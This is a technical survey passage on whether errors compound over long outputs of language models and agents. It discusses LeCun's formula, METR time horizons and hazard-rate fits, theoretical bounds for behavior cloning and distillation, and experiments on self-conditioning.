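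The error rate per token probably differs a great deal between questions. A model might never err on 90% of questions, because it has learned the subject, and err on one token in a hundred on the other 10%. Its average error rate would be one in a thousand, for which the formula predicts that 37% of 1,000-token answers will be correct. The actual figure would be 90%, because nearly all the errors would fall in answers that already contain one.

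The error rate can also change within an answer. In a proof, choosing a method may be hard and the rest routine. If the error rate at step $t$ were $0.1/t$, the probability of success would be about 47% after 1,000 steps and about 24% after a million. A rising rate would make long answers fail more often than the formula predicts, and experiments on self-conditioning have found that models err more often when their context contains their own errors.

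Most tokens aren't critical. LeCun's definition of $e$ allows for this, because a harmless synonym doesn't take an answer outside the set of correct ones. But the usual measures of accuracy on gold text don't give $e$, because they count the synonym as a miss. If only one token in 20 can ruin an answer, and the model gets 99.9% of those right, the half-success length is about 13,900 tokens, compared with 693 if every token could ruin it.

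The argument depends most on the premise that no error can be repaired. If a model notices and corrects nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the half-success length rises to 6,931 tokens. The success rate still declines exponentially with length, but more slowly. External checks can help more. At an error rate of 0.001, a program of 6,930 tokens written in one go works about one time in a thousand. If the program is instead divided into ten parts of 693 tokens, each with a reliable test, and the model can try each part up to ten times, the whole program works about 99% of the time. A single attempt at a part succeeds half the time, so all ten attempts fail about once in 1,000 cases. On average, the model writes about twice as many tokens as the finished program contains.

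This example works only if a test catches every error and attempts fail independently of one another. Tests for code often come close to catching every error, but tests for essays don't. Data on repeated attempts by AI agents show that their failures are often not independent.

### METR's task lengths and Ord's half-life

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using software tools and reading the results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure of how long a task an agent can handle. They gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each task takes a skilled person. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time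 horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. This length is in human time, and the agent usually works much faster.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simpler curve fitted the data about as well. It has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it hasn't failed yet. Its success on a task of length $t$ is then

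$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive element. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The length it can complete with 99% reliability is only 1/69 of $T_{50}$, by the same arithmetic that gave 69 steps for $p = 0.99$.

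Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He called the evidence suggestive and didn't know whether the pattern would hold for other tasks.

The measured horizons already differed from the constant-hazard prediction that the 80% horizon is about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a factor of about 4, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported factors between 4 and 6 across models, all above the predicted 3.1.

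Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds a parameter $k$ for how the hazard changes:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Factors of 4 to 6 between the two horizons correspond to $k$ between about 0.63 and 0.82, so the two results agree. In February 2026, Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. The table compares the success rates that the three values of $k$ imply for the same 50% horizon.

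| Task length | Constant hazard, $k=1$ | Agents, $k=0.6$ | People, $k=0.37$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The agents do better than LeCun's formula predicts on tasks beyond their horizon and worse on easy ones. Hamilton read the falling hazard rate as evidence that models don't accumulate errors and even improve as they go.

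### Falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

That reading doesn't follow from the curve. Tasks that take people equally long can still differ in difficulty, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his first paper. If each task has its own constant hazard, the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The average hazard then falls with length even though the hazard within each task stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind METR fits can't establish that the hazard falls within tasks or rule out that it rises.

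METR usually has a model attempt each task six times. If the model had an even chance of success on every attempt at tasks near its horizon, all six runs would end the same way only about 3% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. In this respect, GPT-5 resembles the imaginary model that understands 90% of its questions. An agent's success depends much more on which task it has than on an accumulation of random errors.

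Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allow the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the hazard were constant, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones.

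Zhao used the repeated runs to look for changes within tasks. If the hazard is constant in each task, two runs of a one-hour task face as much risk together as one run of a similar two-hour task. More generally, the chance that both runs of a task of length $t$ succeed is

$$P_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t),$$

where $S$ is the success curve for single runs and $k$ now describes the hazard within a task. A factor below 2 means that the hazard rises. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes in four runs was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

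In Zhao's own estimates, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the estimates pointed to a rising one. In the newer dataset, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but the same estimates would appear if tasks got harder for an AI faster than they got longer for a person. Zhao writes that researchers need to run the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

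### Tasks that take people a day or more

During this debate, models' time horizons grew. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR (2026) had just enlarged that collection, but only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

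In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

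Models now finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, which refutes LeCun's premises that every token is critical and that no error can be repaired. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during such a task and succeeds half the time. If both premises held, it could make a mistake only about once in 144,000 tokens. Agents make mistakes more often than that, so their success depends on errors being harmless or repairable. METR's example of a task lasting several hours is debugging, where each fix reveals a new problem. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs of an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was already much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

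The repeated runs refute a third premise, that one error rate applies to every task of the same length. We still don't know whether the rate is constant within a task. The data also contradict LeCun's conclusion that developers couldn't fix the problem without a redesign. The formula sets no lower limit on $e$, and Ord calculated that halving the hazard rate every seven months would produce the growth in horizons that Kwa and colleagues had measured. The systems that achieved this growth still write one token at a time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and other software around the model. If he is right, the "no repair" premise may have been more accurate for a bare language model in 2023 than for an agent that can run its own code.

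For any given model, success still falls as tasks get longer. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is far from reliable. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. The uncertainty is larger at 99% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The Weibull curve implies a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and Ord notes that the available data can't show which curve is right.

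## When cloning does not accumulate errors: theory since 2023

Unlike LeCun's formula, Ross and Bagnell's bound of $T^2\epsilon$ concerns a problem specific to cloning. For more than a decade, researchers took the bound to mean that cloned policies need many more demonstrations as tasks get longer. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that a policy trained with the SFT loss may need no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one. Their proof assumes that the learner's model can represent the expert exactly, and much of the later work examines what happens when it can't.

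### A bound without the horizon

Suppose an expert writes $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, where $H$ is the horizon (written $T$ in the earlier formulas). The policy class $\Pi$ contains every policy that the learner's model could implement with some choice of parameters. The problem is realizable if $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy $\pi^*$, and misspecified if it doesn't. For simplicity, assume that $\Pi$ is finite, with $|\Pi|$ members. The total reward for a task lies between 0 and $R$, so $R = 1$ if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$.

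Because the SFT loss is the negative log probability of the whole response, minimizing it selects the policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. The proof measures how far $\hat\pi$ is from the expert by the squared Hellinger distance between their probabilities $P$ and $Q$ for whole responses $y$:

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2 = 2 - 2\sum_y \sqrt{P(y)\,Q(y)}.$$

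The distance is 0 if the two policies are identical and 2 if they never write the same response.

Since the expert's policy is itself in $\Pi$, training can only select a different policy if that policy makes the demonstrations at least as probable as the expert's policy does. For a policy at distance $D^2$, the chance of this is at most $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-nD^2/2}$. The reason is that the square root of the ratio between the two probabilities averages $1-D^2/2$ per demonstration, so its product over many demonstrations rarely reaches 1. Multiplying by $|\Pi|$ covers every policy in the class. Setting the result equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $D^2$ gives

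$$D^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $H$ does not appear because the argument treats each complete demonstration as a single draw.

The rest of the proof uses this distance to bound the lost reward. Suppose the expert always gives the same response to a prompt, and let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner departs from it anywhere. The learner loses reward only when it departs, and then at most $R$, so its average loss is at most $R\rho$. In text generation, the learner writes the expert's exact response with probability $1-\rho$, so the distance is $2-2\sqrt{1-\rho}$. This is at least $\rho$, so the average loss is at most $R$ times the distance.

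For environments in general, Foster and colleagues prove that $\rho \le 4D^2$. They use the fact that a departure somewhere in the run is equally likely whether the learner or the expert is in control, because the two runs are the same up to the first departure. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate it. Putting the steps together,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 4R\,D^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

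With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the distance is at most 0.0037 and the lost reward is at most 0.015. If the expert is always right, the learner is right at least 98.5% of the time, whether its responses are ten tokens long or ten thousand.

These numbers don't carry over to real models, so the useful part of the result is how the loss depends on length. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the formula would require about nine trillion demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 0.01. Foster and colleagues also give versions for infinite classes, which replace $\log|\Pi|$ with a measure of the class's complexity. For a linear policy with $d$ parameters, for example, the squared distance shrinks roughly as $d/n$.

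### Why the quadratic bound still holds

The earlier junction example shows how both results can be true. A learner that turned into the field one time in ten had an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, and $T^2\epsilon$ was 10 steps. If the road is ten times longer and the learner still takes the wrong turn one time in ten, its average error rate falls to 0.0001 and $T^2\epsilon$ rises to 100 steps, which is still a tenth of the journey.

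In this example, the quadratic growth appears only if $\epsilon$ stays at 0.001 as the road gets longer. At 1,000 steps, the learner would then take the wrong turn every time. But a longer road does not make the junction harder to learn from the same number of recordings. Ross and Bagnell's analysis starts from the average error per step, which is the same whether the errors are spread over many runs or concentrated in a few. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that a run contains any error, and their bound does not depend on $H$.

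The error per step need not shrink as tasks get longer. A learner that errs at every step in one run out of 1,000, and makes no errors in the other 999, has $\epsilon = 0.001$ at any length. On average, it still loses at most a thousandth of the maximum reward.

The table compares upper bounds on the lost reward, up to constant factors, when the expert is deterministic. $L$ is the logarithm of the number of policies available at one step. The recoverability parameter $\mu$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards.

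| Analysis | One reward of 0 to 1 for the whole task | A reward of 0 to 1 at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older analysis of cloning | $HL/n$ | $H^2L/n$ |
| DAgger | $\mu HL/n$ | $\mu HL/n$ |
| Log loss, shared parameters | $L/n$ | $HL/n$ |
| Log loss, separate parameters for each step | $HL/n$ | $H^2L/n$ |

Language models use the same parameters at every position, so every token of a demonstration helps to train the same policy. If each step had separate parameters, a longer task would require learning more of them, and the error would again depend on the horizon for this reason. DAgger can help in that case. With shared parameters and a reward at every step, no method can improve on $H/n$ in general, even if it can query the expert and every mistake is easy to recover from.

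DAgger can still outperform cloning in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is a complicated random choice, but a simple second action can repair any mistake in the first. Cloning needs many demonstrations to copy the first action, while DAgger needs only a few attempts to learn the repair, an advantage unrelated to the task's length.

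### Experts who act at random

People rarely write the same answer twice, so the argument about exact copies fails for most text. Even a perfect copy of a random expert would usually write something different from what the expert wrote. For this case Foster and colleagues prove a bound whose main term is

$$\sqrt{6\,\sigma^2 D^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*})}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the sum, over all steps, of the average squared change in expected reward caused by the expert's random choices. It is at most $R^2$, so the guarantee still doesn't depend on length when each response gets a single reward.

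Reducing the loss tenfold takes about ten times as many demonstrations if the expert is deterministic, but about a hundred times as many if it is stochastic. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is proportional to $H^2$, even if the learner can query the expert.

Much of the randomness in text should add little to this bound. If an expert sometimes writes "Paris" and sometimes "The capital is Paris", the variation adds nothing to $\sigma^2$ because both answers earn the same reward, while varying between right and wrong answers adds a lot. The proof still requires $\Pi$ to contain the expert's exact mixture of wordings, which is a strong assumption when a small model copies a large one.

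### A walker, an arcade game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training a neural network as the expert, recording its behavior, and training a new network on the recordings. The problem was realizable because both networks had the same design. They scaled the rewards so that their range did not grow with the length of the task.

Two of the tasks can be made longer or shorter without changing their difficulty. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, the player shoots at enemies. Lengthening the tasks from 50 to 500 steps did not clearly change how much reward the walker lost, and it slightly reduced the reward lost in Beamrider. Longer recordings contain more examples of the same behavior, which may explain the improvement.

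Results were less favorable in the test closest to language modeling, in which a small GPT-2-style model had to correctly complete a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds. With the number of demonstrations fixed, its failure rate rose with the length of the completion. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, so that the expert needs a more complex network. As evidence, they report that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also grew with length. In a car game with obstacles, both this measure and the lost reward grew only a little.

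The explanation is plausible, but a correlation across two tasks is weak evidence for it. Accumulating errors would also make long completions fail more often. The experiments used a newly trained expert for each length. Using one expert for all lengths, as with the walker, would have better tested whether length itself does harm.

### Noise from training

The proof also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, but Foster and colleagues extend the bound to training that falls short of this. If the final loss exceeds the minimum by $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per demonstration, the bound on lost reward rises by an amount proportional to $R\,\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$, with no factor of $H$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) objects that neural networks cannot find the lowest-loss policy and says that nobody has studied how the remaining error affects performance,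 but the extended bound covers this case.

However, $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the excess for a whole response. An excess of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.01 over 100 tokens and 1 over 10,000. With $R = 1$, the guarantee is worthless at 10,000 tokens. To keep it useful, training would have to reduce the excess per token as responses get longer.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how much damage small training errors can do. Developers compute each update to a network from a small random batch of examples, so every update is noisy. Block and colleagues trained imitators for the same simulated walker on 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each. The expert was deterministic, and the imitator's network could represent it.

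The cloning loss fell smoothly, but the reward swung between high and low, sometimes from one update to the next. The swings continued even with an unlimited supply of new recordings, so a lack of data was not the cause. Larger networks and standard regularization did not stop them. Larger batches and a faster decrease in the learning rate stopped the swings, but they made training slower or required more compute.

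The cheapest remedy was to average the parameters over the course of training. If $\theta_t$ are the parameters after update $t$, the averaged parameters are

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.001$, the average mostly reflects the last few thousand updates, and much of their noise cancels out. In every setup that Block and colleagues tried, averaging reduced the swings and never lowered the reward.

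Their explanation is that a walker can be close to falling over while its actions are still close to the expert's. The cloning loss is nearly the same for a policy that just keeps its balance and one that just loses it. They also construct a smooth physical system in which an imitator stays within a small distance $\delta$ of the expert, where $\delta$ now measures the difference in actions. The cloning loss grows at most in proportion to $H\delta^2$, while the lost reward can grow exponentially with $H\delta$.

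To see whether language models behave similarly, Block and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter model on simple children's stories and used greedy decoding to continue the same opening after successive updates. In one story, Tim and his dog Spot find a ball and quarrel over it. One update later they share it, and a few updates after that they quarrel again. Averaging the parameters made training more stable and gave the lowest perplexity.

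This is weaker evidence than the walker's falls, because a story about a quarrel is no worse than one about sharing. Block and colleagues measured how much the outputs of neighboring models differed, but did not score the quality of those outputs. Greedy decoding also exaggerates small changes, since it switches to a different token as soon as that token becomes even slightly more probable than the current choice. The experiment shows that long outputs are sensitive to noise, but not that they contain more errors.

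### When the model class does not contain the expert

A small model often can't represent a large teacher exactly, and no model exactly represents the people who write its demonstrations. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how close SFT then comes to the best policy in the class. They looked for guarantees of the form

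$$D^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}) + \text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

If $C$ is 1, training eventually finds a policy as close to the expert as any in the class. For the ordinary log loss, $C$ grows in proportion to the horizon, and it can be infinite if some policies give zero probability to tokens that the expert uses.

An invented example shows why length matters. Suppose the expert has one response to each prompt and the class contains only two policies. Policy A always reproduces the expert's response, except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of 0.01. Policy B reproduces the whole response with probability 0.67 on every prompt. The table gives each policy's average SFT loss.

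| Response length | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.46 | 0.40 |

SFT correctly selects policy A when responses have 100 tokens, but selects policy B when they have 1,000, although A is still right on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts. The log loss penalizes A's rare failure once per token, so the penalty grows with length until it outweighs A's success on the other prompts.

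This problem differs from classical error accumulation because Policy B does not make a first mistake that leads to others. Training selected the wrong policy because of how the loss weights failures, and the choice would be just as wrong if every response ended at its first mistake.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that another method, the $\rho$-estimator, keeps $C$ constant regardless of response length. It replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so one very bad response can't dominate the total. But it has to compare the probabilities that each candidate policy and its strongest rival give to complete responses, which is impractical for a neural network.

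They also prove that no method that adds up separate losses for each token can guarantee a $C$ that grows more slowly than $H$. This barrier may matter little in practice. The proof uses policies with separate parameters for each step, and a best policy whose squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$. For 100 tokens, that is about $10^{-30}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The example with two policies shows that the growth of $C$ for the ordinary log loss does not depend on such tiny distances.

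A method that isn't limited to token losses might do better, but it would probably need much more computation. Rohatgi and colleagues studied simple models that calculate token probabilities from a fixed set of features. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ nearly constant even for these models. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm can reduce $C$ to about $H/K$ for any fixed $K$, but it needs more computation as $K$ increases.

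How misspecification is measured also affects whether the error bound depends on the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove a horizon-free bound for experts that are close to the policy class by a stricter measure, which heavily penalizes policies that give the expert's responses very low probabilities. Policy A would not count as close by this measure. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions another approach, by Viano and colleagues, in which the learner only has to represent how valuable each action is to the expert.

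### Experts with occasional random errors

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, found a further condition under which length matters. They assume that a good expert acts at random with probability $\eta$ at each step, and that the learner should do as well as the expert would without this noise. Cloning then requires a number of demonstrations proportional to

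$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}.$$

For $\eta = 0.01$, this factor is about 2.8 at 100 steps and about 24,000 at 1,000. The chance that a demonstration contains no random action shrinks at nearly the same rate as the factor grows. If the learner can query the noisy expert at states the learner itself reaches, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the horizon, at most $H^2$.

In one experiment, a model learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from an expert with 20% noise. In another, a model learned to solve grade-school math problems from an expert that sampled at a temperature of 4. Sriraman and colleagues' version of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and a teacher scores each token, did much better than cloning in both experiments. With clean experts, the two methods performed about equally well. A temperature of 4 is far higher than developers normally use, so the math experiment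 is weak evidence of how much noise matters in ordinary training data.

The theorem also depends on the learner's goal. If the learner only has to match the noisy expert, Foster and colleagues' guarantee still applies. The exponential factor arises when a developer wants the learner to outperform imperfect demonstrations without querying the expert further.

### SFT on an expert from the same base model

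In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested realizability directly in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an expert, then trained the original base model to imitate that expert, either by SFT on the expert's responses or by on-policy distillation. Because the student and the expert had the same architecture, the student could in principle match the expert exactly.

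| Task | Base model | Expert outside the student's class | Response limit during expert training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Ground-truth solutions | 1,024 tokens |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, first fine-tuned on reasoning examples | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4,096 tokens |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Not tested | 8,192 tokens |

In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as $8 \times 3 \times (2-1) = 24$. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. DeepScaleR is a collection of harder problems, and Zhang and colleagues used two sets of competition questions, MATH and AIME, to test the models trained on it.

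On all three tasks, SFT on the expert from the same base model matched that expert's accuracy. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster. Zhang and colleagues tried SFT on experts outside the student's class on two of the tasks, and on both the student was much less accurate than those experts, even though DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves more than 95% of GSM8K problems.

Poor generalization and forgetting, which researchers often describe as defects of SFT, also depended on the choice of expert in these experiments. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than in training, students of the realizable expert did about as well as the expert, whether trained by SFT or on-policy distillation. Students trained by SFT on the ground-truth solutions did much worse. During GSM8K training, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most half a point with the realizable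 expert and by more than two points with DeepSeek.

These results are good evidence that cloning need not suffer from accumulating errors, even when responses may run to thousands of tokens. They are less conclusive about whether realizability is the cause. Reinforcement learning usually leaves a model's writing fairly close to where it started, and on all three tasks a penalty discouraged the expert from moving far from its base model, so the student copied text much like its own. Ground-truth equations and DeepSeek's solutions may be beyond what the student's parameters can represent, but they also differ from its own writing in style and in the amount of reasoning they show. Separating these explanations would require an expert that the student can represent but that writes very differently from the student.

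The experiments also don't compare SFT with on-policy distillation when both use the same expert from outside the class. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that on-policy distillation does better in that case. The exposure bias that Wang and colleagues measured fits the claim, since their students were smaller than their teachers. For example, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned from one with 7 billion. But they had no students the same size as their teachers, so we can't tell from their data how much of the bias came from the difference in size.

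### A one-step argument for on-policy training

Zhang and colleagues then show how SFT can fail without errors accumulating. When the whole response is a single action, $H = 1$, so no earlier mistake can affect a later step.

Suppose an expert demonstrates solutions to 100 math problems. The expert usually writes a short solution that the student can't produce. For each problem, the student can produce two longer solutions, one right and one wrong. The expert writes the right long solution once in 1,000 times and never writes the wrong one. From 10,000 demonstrations, or 100 per problem, the student will see a solution it can produce for only about 10 of the problems. It has to guess on the other 90, so its accuracy is about 55%, although the expert is always right and the student could produce a right solution to every problem.

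In general, let $\pi^*_{\Pi}$ be the best policy in the student's class and $\pi^e$ the expert's policy. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C^e = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_{\Pi}(y\mid x)}{\pi^e(y\mid x)},$$

which is 1,000 in the example. In the worst case, the student's lost reward is at least proportional to $C^e\log|\Pi|/n$, up to the point where it has learned almost nothing. If the expert is realizable and optimal, the two policies can be the same and $C^e$ is 1.

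On-policy training avoids the problem in this example because the student can write one of its long solutions and ask how probable the expert finds it. The answer is 0.001 for the right solution and 0 for the wrong one, so one query per problem is enough. This works only if the expert's scores favor correct answers among those that the student can actually write. Zhang and colleagues state the condition by splitting the score into three parts:

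$$\text{score}(x,y) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x).$$

The reward $r$ measures correctness, $h$ represents the expert's other preferences, such as brevity, and $b$ depends only on the prompt. If those other preferences can raise a worse policy's score by at most $\delta_\alpha$, then a student whose average score is within $\epsilon$ of the highest possible earns a reward within $(\epsilon+\delta_\alpha)/\alpha$ of the best. A teacher that strongly prefers short answers could therefore mislead a student that needs long ones.

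On-policy distillation raised a small student's average accuracy on AIME from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same size. The estimated limit on lost reward was also smaller for Skywork. Zhang and colleagues calculated this limit from models saved during the same training runs, so it explains the result afterwards but doesn't show that developers could have predicted which teacher would work better.

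A student can also differ greatly from its expert without performing much worse. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its outputs. The distributions of their response lengths differed by 30%, and their shares of responses containing "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but their accuracy on AIME differed by only 5.5 points. All of these differences would add to the Hellinger distance, so bounds based on it can greatly overstate the lost reward when the setting is misspecified.

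### Length inside the coverage coefficient

Treating a response as one action removes $H$ from the formulas, but length may still have an effect. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratios in $C^e$ also multiply across tokens. If the best student policy gives each token of a suitable solution 1.1 times the probability that the expert gives it, the ratio is about 14,000 after 100 tokens and about 190 million after 200. For on-policy training, Zhang and colleagues obtain a guarantee that replaces $C^e$ with similar ratios between the best student policy and the student's starting model. These ratios should be smaller, but they can also multiply with length.

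Agent tasks fit the one-step picture even less well, because a mistaken command can delete a file or produce an error message that appears in none of the demonstrations. The general theorem by Foster and colleagues covers such environments if the expert is realizable. But all three tasks in the June experiments required a single written answer, with no tools, so those experiments can't show whether SFT would match a realizable expert over hundreds of commands.

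Shared parameters may also help less in such tasks, because the end of a programming task can involve quite different work from the beginning, whereas a walker's five-hundredth step is much like its fifth. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied agents that type commands into a terminal, using demonstrations of up to about 16,000 tokens. Training on longer portions of the demonstrations taught the agents behavior that shorter portions leave out. But the histories leading up to the later steps varied more, which made those steps harder to learn from a limited number of examples. Training beyond a certain length also coincided with agents that persisted too long.

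## Measured decline over long outputs, 2025 to 2026

On most long tasks the later steps are harder, so the model's own earlier output may not be the cause of a rising error rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested language models on a task whose steps are all equally hard, then altered the models' earlier answers to see how this affected the later ones.

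### Keeping a running sum

The model first receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the user names one word. The model has to look up that word's number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total, without writing out any reasoning. The task doesn't test knowledge, because the dictionary stays in the context, or planning, because the user's words determine every step.

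Suppose that "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "cable" −32, and that the model slips in the second turn.

| Turn | Word | True total | Model's reply | Correct update? | No mistake so far? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | yes | yes |
| 2 | coach | 57 | 67 | no | no |
| 3 | cable | 25 | 35 | yes | no |

Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, and this run counts as a failure from the second turn on. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest reply equals the previous reply plus the new number. The third turn is correct by that measure, since 67 − 32 is 35. Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't lower turn accuracy, which falls only if the model makes new mistakes more often. In Kääriäinen's example of copied zeros and ones, turn accuracy would stay at 99.9% no matter how many symbols were wrong.

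Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, in 100 runs each. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, task accuracy would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. Falling that far by turn 15 requires an average error rate of at least 4.5%. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, though more slowly in larger models.

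Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them, were almost always right over many turns. When the user gave the numbers directly and the model only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. The task was much harder when the model had to both look up the numbers and keep the total. The same trends appeared at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the decline.

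### Context length and self-conditioning

By turn 100 the context is long, and it also contains whatever mistakes the model has made. To separate these two influences, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, of which a chosen share $e$ was wrong. Write $A_1$ for turn accuracy on the first turn and $A_{100}(e)$ for turn accuracy on turn 100 after such a history. The decline then splits into two parts:

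$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \big[A_1 - A_{100}(0)\big] + \big[A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)\big].$$

In the first bracket every earlier reply is correct, so the drop in accuracy comes from the length of the context. The second bracket compares histories of the same length that differ only in their errors, so it measures self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on turn 1, 90% on turn 100 after a flawless history, and 70% on turn 100 after a history with many errors. It has lost 9 percentage points to length and 20 to self-conditioning.

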